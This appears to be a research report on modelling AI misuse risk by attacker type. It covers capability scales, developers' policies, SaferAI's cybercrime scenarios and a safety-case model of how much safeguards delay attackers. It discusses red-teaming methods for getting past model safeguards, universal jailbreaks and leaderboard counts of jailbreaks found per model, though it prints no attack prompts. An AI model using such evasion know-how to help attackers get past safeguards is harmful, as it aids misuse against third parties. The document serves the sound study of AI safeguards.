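RAND published its operational capacity (OC) scale in 2024, in a report on protecting AI models from theft. OC1 covers amateurs who spend several days and up to $1,000 on an operation. OC2 is roughly one competent professional working alone for a few weeks, with up to $10,000 and their own equipment. OC3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million and existing attack infrastructure. OC4 covers the standard operations of institutions with leading hacking abilities, such as state agencies, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable of these institutions.

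The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a skilled individual with $50,000 and a year to work doesn't fit either OC2 or OC3 very well. An insider belongs in OC3 because of their access, even though they may have no budget or team.

RAND's levels describe operations rather than attackers, and a state agency can run a cheap operation against an easy target. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, adapts the scale to attackers by defining an OC3 attacker as one whose operations reach OC3 at most, so many of that attacker's operations may be simpler.

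Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that RAND designed the scale for people who steal AI models, while most misuse involves people who use a model against someone else. Google DeepMind treats stealing a model and misusing one as different abilities in its safety policy, arguing that the people who would gain most from AI's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model at the OC3 level.

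### Attackers in company policies

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. The table summarises eight of them.

| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who aren't subject experts | Moderately skilled people with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; teams backed by experts | Nobody |
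| G42 | A person with introductory biology experience | A "determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | Non-experts and experts | Experts; a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors | Expert teams, as a standard of comparison |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people and experts with PhDs | Low-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
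| OpenAI | Novices, experts and terrorists | Professional hackers; "unilateral actors" |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of harm, and xAI describes none for hacking. Google DeepMind is the only developer in the table that names states, although Meta's "group with extensive resources" could include them.

Companies can label the same person differently. Anthropic would describe a biology graduate as having a "basic" technical background, OpenAI would call the graduate a "novice", and Microsoft would call them "medium-skilled". Two companies could therefore both report that their models give little help to novices after testing people with quite different training. Magic's talented undergraduate shows another problem with labels, because this attacker has a student's training and an OC3 budget.

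Anterola and colleagues compared the biological thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026. Each company had a threshold for models that would substantially help people with limited training or resources. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a higher threshold for models that would help experts develop new and more dangerous threats, but Google DeepMind did not. Anthropic had conceded in April that, on a literal reading, many existing models already gave the kind of help its higher threshold described, and said it would probably revise the wording. Meta's April 2026 policy distinguishes skill from resources more clearly than most, listing small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors separately from well-resourced groups of high-skill actors.

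Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, which triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway because of its hacking abilities, but outsiders had no standard set in advance against which to check that decision.

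Vague descriptions of attackers also make tests harder to design. A company that hasn't decided how patient its attacker is can't decide whether a test should allow five attempts or 100. Zhang adds that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other developers that publish their models' weights have mostly not described attackers publicly, even though they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

### One attacker, six attributes

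Zhang proposes replacing labels with a profile of six attributes. Each has five tiers, except for equipment and facilities, which has four. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology:

| Attribute | Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 of 5 | Can run an AI model without relying on a company's service |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 of 5 | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
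| Organisational capacity | 1 of 5 | Works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | 2 of 4 | Can use a shared university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | 1 of 5 | Has less than $1,000 |
| Time horizon | 4 of 5 | Will keep going for one to six months |

"Low-skilled" might fairly describe how this person uses AI, but not their skill in microbiology. RAND's scale doesn't fit well either, because the researcher has an OC1 budget, no team and as much time as an OC3 group. A company that knew only the label "low-skilled" might recruit undergraduates and test whether a model teaches them basic facts. The researcher already knows those facts and is more likely to need help with planning and logistics, so Zhang recommends testing people with doctoral or postdoctoral experience on long planning tasks.

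Zhang's other example is a gang of five criminals who are better with AI than the researcher and have $50,000 to $1 million, but know little about their targets and want to be paid within a week. The useful test for them is whether a model speeds up research on a target. A test designed for the gang would reveal little about the researcher, and vice versa, even though someone might call both "moderately capable".

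Assigning the tiers still takes judgment. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond consumer products, which sounds like tier 1, but assigns tier 2. Zhang also describes the gang's fluency with AI as "intermediate" but assigns tier 3, which Zhang calls "advanced". If Zhang's own ratings can differ from the descriptions by a tier, two companies using the scheme independently may well disagree.

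The six attributes allow 12,500 profiles. The scheme is a good way to specify whom a test represents, and Zhang suggests that companies publish the profile before they run the test. To estimate risk, companies would also need to know how common each profile is and how many people who fit it want to cause harm, which the scheme doesn't estimate.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI tried to supply those numbers for hacking in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method in Murray and colleagues' companion paper to nine scenarios, each of which specifies the attacker's level, the type of target and the type of attack. An OC1 amateur diverts a company's invoice payments. One OC2 attacker buys stolen passwords and threatens to publish a company's data, and another steals logins to sell. In three separate scenarios, OC3 groups knock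 services offline, hold small companies to ransom and hold large companies to ransom. OC4 teams sabotage a small electricity supplier in one scenario and a large one in another, and an OC5 team steals secrets from a defence contractor.

The researchers left out combinations they thought unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and scenarios in which they expected AI to make almost no difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and it is unsurprising that AI raised the risk in most of them.

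For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the method's four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They drew on police reports, security companies' statistics and past cases. One outside expert reviewed each baseline.

The most detailed scenario involves an OC3 group that holds small companies to ransom. The researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal business. They assumed that 200 of these were OC3 groups, that 40% of the 200 attacked companies of the right size, and that 40% of those both locked and stole their victims' data. About 29% of the remaining 32 groups would break in by exploiting a software flaw. That leaves roughly nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

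They estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. Ten people would have time for 150, past successes implied 350, and a group would need 400 to keep its members motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to the group's available time.

The chance of success comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step. The five hardest technical steps have baseline chances of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to 10.9%. Including the easier steps brings the figure down to 8.4%, according to Anterola and colleagues, and SaferAI's researchers use about 10% in their own rough calculations. Ransom payments in this scenario then come to:

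| Factor | Estimate | Running total for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 10 groups |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 2,000 attempts |
| Technical success | About 10% | 200 successful attacks |
| Victims who pay | About 30% | 60 payments |
| Average ransom | About $100,000 | $6 million |

With the 8.4% figure, the total would be about $5 million. The model separately counts victims' recovery costs, which companies face even if they refuse to pay.

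Because the chances of completing each step multiply, modest help with several steps can have a large combined effect. If AI improved the chance of completing each of the five hardest steps by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example), the overall chance of success would rise by 61%.

### Adding AI and uncertainty

To add AI to the model, SaferAI's researchers linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked selected tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given rank. They compared the baseline with the best AI of autumn 2025 and with an AI that could reliably solve all the tasks.

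This ranks AI systems on a single scale, much as the levels do with attackers, and loses some information. The best system on BountyBench had found five of the 47 flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added up these ranks to get 113, then treated the system as if it could find the 14 easiest flaws, whose ranks add up to 105. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so the experts were judging an AI with a different mix of abilities from the real one.

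Each expert gave a range as well as a best guess. The researchers combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the program picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round matters because an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect each of them to do more damage.

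The ranges matter as much as the best guesses. In the ransomware baseline, the researchers thought there was a 5% chance of fewer than one group and a 5% chance of more than 40. For attempts per group, the corresponding limits were 75 and 500. They described such quantities with a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Treating 1 and 40 as the lowest and highest possible values gives a mean of 13.5 groups instead of 10. The same calculation gives a mean of 229 attempts per group instead of 200. Multiplying the two means gives about 3,100 attempts a year, about 55% more than the 2,000 in the table. The true difference would probably be larger, because the researchers allowed for values outside those limits.

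### What the models found

Modeled expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of autumn 2025, and rose again with an AI that could solve every benchmark task. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from attacks that were more successful or more damaging.

The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and OC5 espionage, where the estimated damage fell. This was partly because AI might mislead attackers or slow them down, and partly a side effect of the method. A language model estimated AI's effect for every scenario except ransomware against small companies, and its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its mean, even if the most likely value stays the same. The decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI made those attackers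 less dangerous.

The researchers found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak or strong attackers more. The biggest increase was for the OC1 amateur and one of the falls was for the OC5 team, but the levels in between don't follow a pattern of weaker attackers benefiting more.

The design also makes it hard to tell whom AI helps more, because the type of attack changes with the attacker's level. The amateur commits invoice fraud while the OC5 team steals military secrets, so a difference between them could come from the crime rather than the attacker's skill. The two pairs of matched scenarios don't resolve this, because they change the size of the target and keep the attacker's level the same. SaferAI would have to model the same attack on the same target at two or more levels. The finding is best read as no evidence either way.

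Attackers also vary within a level. When human experts discussed the ransomware scenario, some thought AI would help the weaker OC3 groups but not the stronger ones. Another point raised was that eight brokers account for 80% of the stolen access for sale, and that attacks by ransomware groups are probably just as concentrated. If so, AI could raise the average group's chance of success without adding many successful attacks, because the groups that improved would be the ones that attack least.

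### Why the numbers are weak

Only nine of the 43 human experts SaferAI approached took part. They estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario alone required each expert to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

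The researchers tested this substitution on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated ones. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low. The human estimates could also be wrong, since nobody has measured the true values.

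The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. When estimating the number of attackers, some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to joining the ransomware business. For example, LockBit, once a leading supplier of ransomware, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak policing. One expert's estimate of how many attackers there would be with AI assistance was only a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

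AI benchmark scores have also risen since then. The best Cybench score that SaferAI used was 55%. By July 2026, the leading score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as too easy. For the factors that depend on Cybench, SaferAI's estimates for an AI that solves every Cybench puzzle are now closer to reality than its estimates for the best AI of 2025, but they are also the estimates on which the human experts disagreed most. AI may also help attackers more than a perfect score would suggest, since an AI that can carry out a whole network attack by itself could help in ways that separate puzzles don't measure.

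SaferAI assumed that attackers could use all of an AI's abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a modified open model. SaferAI suggests that later versions of its risk model could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets this access. That chance should be different for each level of attacker, because using one figure for everyone would make safeguards look less effective against amateurs, and more effective against state teams, than they are.

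### A later model and the biological gap

The model that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 builds on SaferAI's. It has five attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5, adapted from RAND's scale for attackers who use AI against other people. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. For example, AT1 attackers in the model make 80 million attempts a year to steal logins or take over accounts. A tenth of these succeed, and each success costs $10,000, or $80 billion in total.

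In this model, public access to an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year, and attackers in the two lowest tiers would cause 73% of it. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion, and a different division could have given the lower tiers a much smaller share. They warn that the 73% share isn't a finding, so it doesn't answer the question that SaferAI's models left open.

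They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. This probably exaggerates the damage from low-tier attacks most, because companies already use AI against phishing and common malware. If defenders cancelled out all the extra low-tier damage, the top three tiers would still add about $18 billion in damage. But that figure also depends on assumptions about attacks and successes, and is better for comparing cases than for predicting losses.

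For biology, Anterola and colleagues produced only a framework, with four levels of attacker: novices with a basic scientific education, people with training at about master's level, expert teams with laboratory access, and state programmes. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and the chance of completing each stage depends on the attacker's level. They concluded that there was too little evidence to quantify the model, mainly because no experts had estimated how much AI helps at each stage.

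An invented example shows why the numbers would have to differ by level. Suppose an attack has two planning steps and two practical steps, and AI raises everyone's chance of completing each planning step from 50% to 100%. If novices have a 5% chance at each practical step, their overall chance of success rises from 0.06% to 0.25%. If an expert team has a 60% chance at each practical step, its overall chance rises from 9% to 36%. Both chances quadruple, but the experts gain 27 percentage points and the novices gain about 0.2. Most biological tests measure help with planning and knowledge, so by themselves they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

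### Attackers who change levels

AI's largest effect may be to move attackers up a level, which models with fixed levels handle badly. SaferAI's models can include these newcomers by raising the number of attackers in a scenario. But the experts must then guess how many people at the level below would become capable of the attack, and lower levels probably contain far more people.

Suppose there are 1,000 OC2 attackers, and AI makes 2% of them capable of the ransomware attack in SaferAI's baseline. The number of groups capable of the attack would rise from 10 to 30. Even if the newcomers succeeded only half as often as the original ten, ransom payments would double from $6 million to $12 million a year. Researchers studying OC3 groups would find that AI hadn't helped them, while those studying OC2 attackers would find that 98% still couldn't carry out the attack.

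The problem is worse for attacks that nobody at a given level currently makes. SaferAI's researchers give the example of amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of such attackers is zero, and multiplying zero always gives zero, so the researchers would have to estimate the number with AI from scratch. Excluding amateurs' attacks on infrastructure from the nine scenarios avoided this difficulty, but it also omitted one of the more worrying ways AI could change who is dangerous.

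SaferAI looked for attackers who would move on to bigger targets. In the ransomware models, more groups attacked small companies, but hardly any more attacked large ones. For electricity suppliers, the number of groups attacking large targets grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks grew more slowly against large targets. These results depend on the simulated experts, so they are only weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers move to bigger targets.

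Attackers can also buy what they lack. The ransomware groups in SaferAI's scenario get their malware from a supplier in exchange for about 20% of each ransom. They can buy a new way into a company's systems for perhaps $10,000 to $50,000. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could barely afford the cheapest of these, while someone with $1 million and no hacking skill could buy several and hire people to use them. Zhang's scheme accounts for this by separating what attackers already have from what they could pay for.

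Because criminals trade with one another, helping attackers at one level can also increase the damage done by those at another. The OC2 broker who steals logins does little direct harm, and most of the damage comes when a ransomware group uses them. SaferAI's researchers estimate that later damage only roughly and suggest linking the models for the two kinds of attacker. Anterola and colleagues make a similar suggestion, because adding up separate attacks ignores cases where one attack makes another possible.

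AI agents also make it harder to assign an attacker a level. The hacktivist whom Anthropic caught in spring 2026 worked alone, which suggests OC2 at most, but used agents to attack 42 organisations in a month, which looks more like an OC3 group. A study of how much AI helps attackers should classify them by their ability without it, but a company planning its defences needs to know what attackers can do with the AI they already have, and would have to reclassify them as models improve. A company that prepared in 2025 for groups of ten professionals may now face the same attacks from one person.

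## Risk models with a spread of effort and skill

Two attackers with the same training and budget can differ greatly in how long they keep trying, and a scale with only a few levels doesn't capture that difference. The risk model that Clymer and colleagues published in May 2025 makes time the main variable. It is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, a hypothetical developer tries to show that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm each year.

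### From testers' hours to attackers' chances

The developer writes a set of harmful requests covering every stage of one kind of attack. Testers try to get these requests answered, in whatever order and wording they like, and a grader compares each answer with what the model would have said without safeguards. This gives one curve per tester, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after each hour the tester spent getting past the safeguards. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them but leaves their accounts open, because bans would reduce the time they spend looking for jailbreaks. For each ban it would have made, it adds the time that a second group of testers needed to get a new account.

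The developer then extends the curves past the end of the test and combines them into *E*(*r*), the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting *r* requests answered. Specialists estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*) and the distribution of the time attackers will spend, *f*(*t*). They also estimate an attacker's chance of success after spending time *t* with no AI assistant, *n*(*t*), and with one that has no safeguards, *u*(*t*).

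The chance of success with a safeguarded assistant, *s*(*t*), comes from shifting the curve for the unprotected one:

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

Here *Q* is the number of requests per month an attacker would make without safeguards, so *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* months. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) months longer, but the attacker gets the same answers and therefore has the same chance of success. If safeguards always add three months, someone who works for six months is as likely to succeed as someone who works for three months with an assistant that has no safeguards.

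The expected harm in a year is *a* × *D* multiplied by the average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers invest each amount of time. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant:

uplift = *a* × *D* × ∫ *s*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* − *a* × *D* × ∫ *n*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The paper's equation for harm with no assistant contains *u*(*t*), the curve for the unprotected assistant, instead of *n*(*t*), the curve for no assistant. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines *n*(*t*) but doesn't use it in any other equation. The printed equation would also make uplift zero or negative however weak the safeguards were, because *s*(*t*) can never be higher than *u*(*t*).

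### Who remains after safeguards

In this invented example, 100 attempts start each year and safeguards cost every attacker three months:

| Time invested | Attempts per year | Chance of success, unprotected | Chance of success, safeguarded | Expected successes, unprotected | Expected successes, safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 9 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.18 | 0.045 |
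| 2 years | 1 | 20% | 18% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Total | 100 | | | 0.38 | 0.225 |

The safeguards prevent 41% of the expected successes, almost entirely by stopping people who would have given up after six months. Losing three months matters much less to someone who has two years. The most persistent attacker accounts for 53% of the expected successes without safeguards and 80% with them. Even if the developer stopped all the six-month attackers, the expected number of successes would fall only to 0.18.

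To calculate the uplift, the developer also needs the chances of success without an AI assistant. If those are 0%, 0.2% and 10%, attackers would have 0.118 expected successes a year without the AI. The uplift is 0.262 without safeguards and 0.107 with them, so the safeguards remove 59% of what the AI added. They also raise the most persistent attacker's share of the uplift from 38% to 75%.

The example gives everyone the same three-month delay, but the testers' curves would show a range of delays. Suppose half of all attackers get past the safeguards immediately and the other half need six months, so the average delay is still three months. Among people who invest six months, half keep their 2% chance of success and half have no time left, so the average chance is 1% instead of 0.5%. If the two-year attacker's chance is 20% with no delay and 16% with a six-month delay, it still averages 18%.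 Expected successes are then 0.27 a year, a fifth more than the 0.225 calculated from the average delay. As with pooled success rates, the developer has to calculate the risk for each kind of attacker before averaging.

One curve per tester makes this possible, but the spread among testers may not match the spread among attackers. The developer Clymer and colleagues describe drops contractors who do much worse than the others, partly to keep the rest motivated. This makes the test stricter, but it also removes the slowest testers, so the remaining curves can't show how many attackers would find the safeguards difficult.

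### Testing the assumptions

The model covers only novices, so the safety case needs a separate claim that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold in any other way. The evidence for that claim is experts' judgment of capability test results. If the assistant also helps trained specialists, the calculation could be right about novices and still badly underestimate the total risk.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the average tester is more competent than the average novice attacker. That is plausible if the developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards and pays them well for succeeding. But in the worked example, most of the remaining risk comes from one attacker in 100, and comparing averages is little help in judging that person's skill. The best tester would have to be at least as good as the most capable attackers, which is much harder to show.

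Testers also have far less time than the most persistent attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examined the instructions given in earlier exercises and found that human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Using a two-week test to predict what someone could do in two years means extending the curve to 52 times its length. Clymer and colleagues want some testing to continue for months, which would help, but the most important part of the curve would still be a guess.

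If testers are better than attackers, their times give a cautious estimate of how long safeguards delay an attacker, but perhaps one too cautious to be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours for one system in 2025, a delay that would hardly affect anyone willing to spend six months. A novice who took 50 times as long would lose about two months of full-time work, which could matter a lot. The developer must therefore either give safeguards almost no credit or guess how much slower novices are. Clymer and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious evaluation could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

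The model uses the same number of attempts with and without AI, although a capable assistant might encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. If it raised the number from 100 to 150 without changing the mix, the uplift with safeguards would roughly double, from 0.107 to 0.22. The model also assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes, so it leaves out any help in making a successful attack more damaging. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. For the number of attempts, that would mean using a deliberately high figure, but there is little evidence about how high it needs to be.

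### When everyone gets the same jailbreak

The model treats attempts as independent, but a universal jailbreak affects many of them at once. If someone publishes one that removes the whole three-month delay, and the developer doesn't fix it, expected successes in the example rise from 0.225 back to 0.38 a year. The old test results no longer apply, as in the earlier fraud example. A link between attempts doesn't by itself change the expected number of successes, because expected values add whether or not events are independent.

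Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release. Testers look for new jailbreaks themselves, search for them online and buy them on black markets, and the developer updates its risk estimate as they find more. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and a real developer would replace it with its own.

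A simulation tested whether a month would be fast enough if a jailbreak suddenly made a deployment's safeguards useless. Attackers who were already working kept their progress and then advanced at the unprotected rate. The estimated risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a jailbreak speeds up an attack but doesn't complete it. That margin depends on the invented inputs, including the threshold, so another developer might have much less time.

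The reply is reasonable for slow attacks if the developer learns about the jailbreak promptly. But the people best able to find a jailbreak may keep it to themselves, in which case testers can't buy it. Continuous testing is therefore a better defence against widely shared jailbreaks than against private ones.

The reply also depends on attackers making a fixed number of requests a day and gaining nothing from extra ones. That might be true of someone who has to see the result of one laboratory step before knowing what to ask about the next. But a better-prepared attacker could ask hundreds of questions on the day a jailbreak appears, save the answers, and still have them after the jailbreak is repaired a month later. To account for this, the developer would need to know how many of an attacker's questions can be planned in advance, which depends partly on the attacker's domain skill.

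Persistent attackers are also more likely to be active when a jailbreak appears. If attempts in the worked example start evenly through the year, about 14 are under way at any moment, of which 7.5 last a month, 4.5 last six months and two last two years. The two-year attackers make 1% of the attempts but are about 14% of those who could use a new jailbreak immediately.

Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of fast attacks. If a jailbreak lets someone cause serious harm within days, a one-month response is too slow. Many computer intrusions would be that fast. ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, took over a company's cloud systems in three hours.

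### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A developer can also try to estimate what attackers beyond its own testers could do. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the highest values in a sample to predict the highest values in a much larger one. Engineers use it to plan for floods bigger than any on record.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to requests. Each request has some probability *p* of producing a harmful reply, which may be tiny. They converted *p* to a score,

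*x* = −ln(−ln *p*)

which is higher for riskier requests. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above *x* falls roughly in a straight line as *x* rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to estimate the riskiest request in a much larger set.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest one by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases, each reducing it by another quarter, bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest request in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance. A developer could predict this without finding any request that produced a harmful reply even 1% of the time.

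Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests that a model had written about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method based on the whole sample were too low 72% of the time. But their method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

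The forecasts are about requests rather than the people who send them. They assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies and that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Skilled attackers violate both assumptions because they keep changing their requests until something works.

To forecast attackers' ability, a developer would need a success rate for each of several hundred testers, all facing the same targets with the same time and information. The testers would also have to be a random sample of attackers, which no company can recruit. Public contests provide enough people, but a method that relies on the highest scores can't work when the leaders tie for the maximum, as they did in the large 2025 contest.

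At the top of the range, hobbyists' scores can't show how much better a state team is, because a team with its own tools and years of experience isn't just an unusually good hobbyist. Extreme-value methods can only predict how good the best hobbyist in 100,000 might be, assuming hobbyists vary smoothly.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made forecasts of this kind more efficient by measuring small probabilities with fewer replies. They altered a model so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

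They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance when much the same request was worded differently. None of the rewordings was designed as an attack, so two people with no elicitation skill could get very different results just from how they phrased a question. A developer that tested only one wording per request could easily mistake these chance differences for differences in skill.

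Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first, and they seem to have split the rewordings at random, so both sets would have contained versions of the same requests. The method also needs access to a model's weights, which outside testers of the leading closed models don't have.

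### Adding types of attacker

Instead of extending one distribution, a developer can add a separate calculation for each type of attacker. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues' model, this becomes

harm = Σ *a*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ × ∫ *s*ᵢ(*t*) *f*ᵢ(*t*) d*t*

with one term for each type *i*. Specialists can then have a higher chance of success, lose less time to safeguards and cause more damage than novices. SaferAI did something similar for hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with a separate scenario for each kind of attack.

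The rarest type of attacker can determine the answer. Suppose the worked example also includes a specialist who attempts an attack once every ten years on average, has a 50% chance of success despite the safeguards, and causes ten times as much harm as a novice. This adds 0.5 units of expected harm a year to the novices' 0.225. One attempt a century would add 0.05 units, and one a year would add 5. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, and testing more novices wouldn't provide it.

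Anterola and colleagues' July 2026 model of cybercrime shows how assumptions can determine the comparison between attacker types in advance. In the model, AI increases the number of attacks, but it raises the chance of success only for the lowest three of the five attacker tiers. The chance of completing each step of an attack doesn't depend on the attacker's tier. In the model's simplest form, a single multiplier scales all the extra harm according to how widely the developer releases the AI, so restricting access would stop amateurs and state teams equally well. The model is therefore more useful for identifying missing measurements than for showing which attackers benefit most.

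### Assuming the worst

With a worst-case bound, a developer doesn't have to estimate how common each type is. The simplest bound in Clymer and colleagues' model assumes that the safeguards fail completely, which gives 0.38 expected successes in the worked example. If the developer could accept that much risk, it wouldn't need to know how good the safeguards were. But the bound still depends on the estimated number of attempts and on how much time people invest, so it assumes the worst only about the safeguards.

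Upper bounds on attackers' effort can easily make a risk estimate too high to be useful. If all 100 attackers in the example were as persistent as the one who invests two years, there would be 18 successes a year with safeguards, 80 times the original estimate. A developer that took this figure seriously might never release anything. Suppose instead that at most five of the 100 invest two years, with the four extra coming from the one-month group. Expected successes would then be at most 0.945 a year. This bound is more useful, but the developer needs a good reason for choosing five instead of ten.

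Some bounds come from tests in which nobody succeeded. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, combined 67 mostly public techniques into jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. This standard is looser than Clymer and colleagues' definition.

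| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 combinations guided by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues report that the experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models. The experts tried half as many combinations, so each of theirs was about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker choosing at random would have spent about $58 on average to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These figures would greatly overestimate the cost for someone with the experts' judgment.

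For the other two models, Timm and colleagues calculated the minimum an attacker would probably have to spend. They found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of the 67 techniques, so at 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal jailbreaks. This bound doesn't apply to attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they left out.

GPT-5.6 shows how much that can matter. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, who had inside information, did find universal jailbreaks for it. They may have attacked earlier versions of the safeguards, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who used the zero result to estimate the risk from skilled attackers would have been badly wrong.

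A mixture of attacker types can help a developer choose between two safeguards, because it shows which attackers each one would stop and because some input errors will affect both options equally. A bound is safer when one successful attack would be catastrophic, provided that it covers the attackers who matter and isn't so high that no model could pass.

### Giving testers an advantage

Testers can also get help to make up for their lack of time or skill. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that attackers may put in much more effort than a company's red team. They propose telling testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the safeguards. If the testers still fail, the developer has some reason to think a more determined attacker would fail against the system with its full safeguards.

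This is much cheaper than paying people to attack a model for two years. In the worked example, testers who know how the filters work might need one month instead of three to get past them. If attackers also needed only one month, the six-month group's chance of success might be about 1.4% and the two-year attacker's about 19.3%. Expected successes would rise from 0.225 to 0.32 a year.

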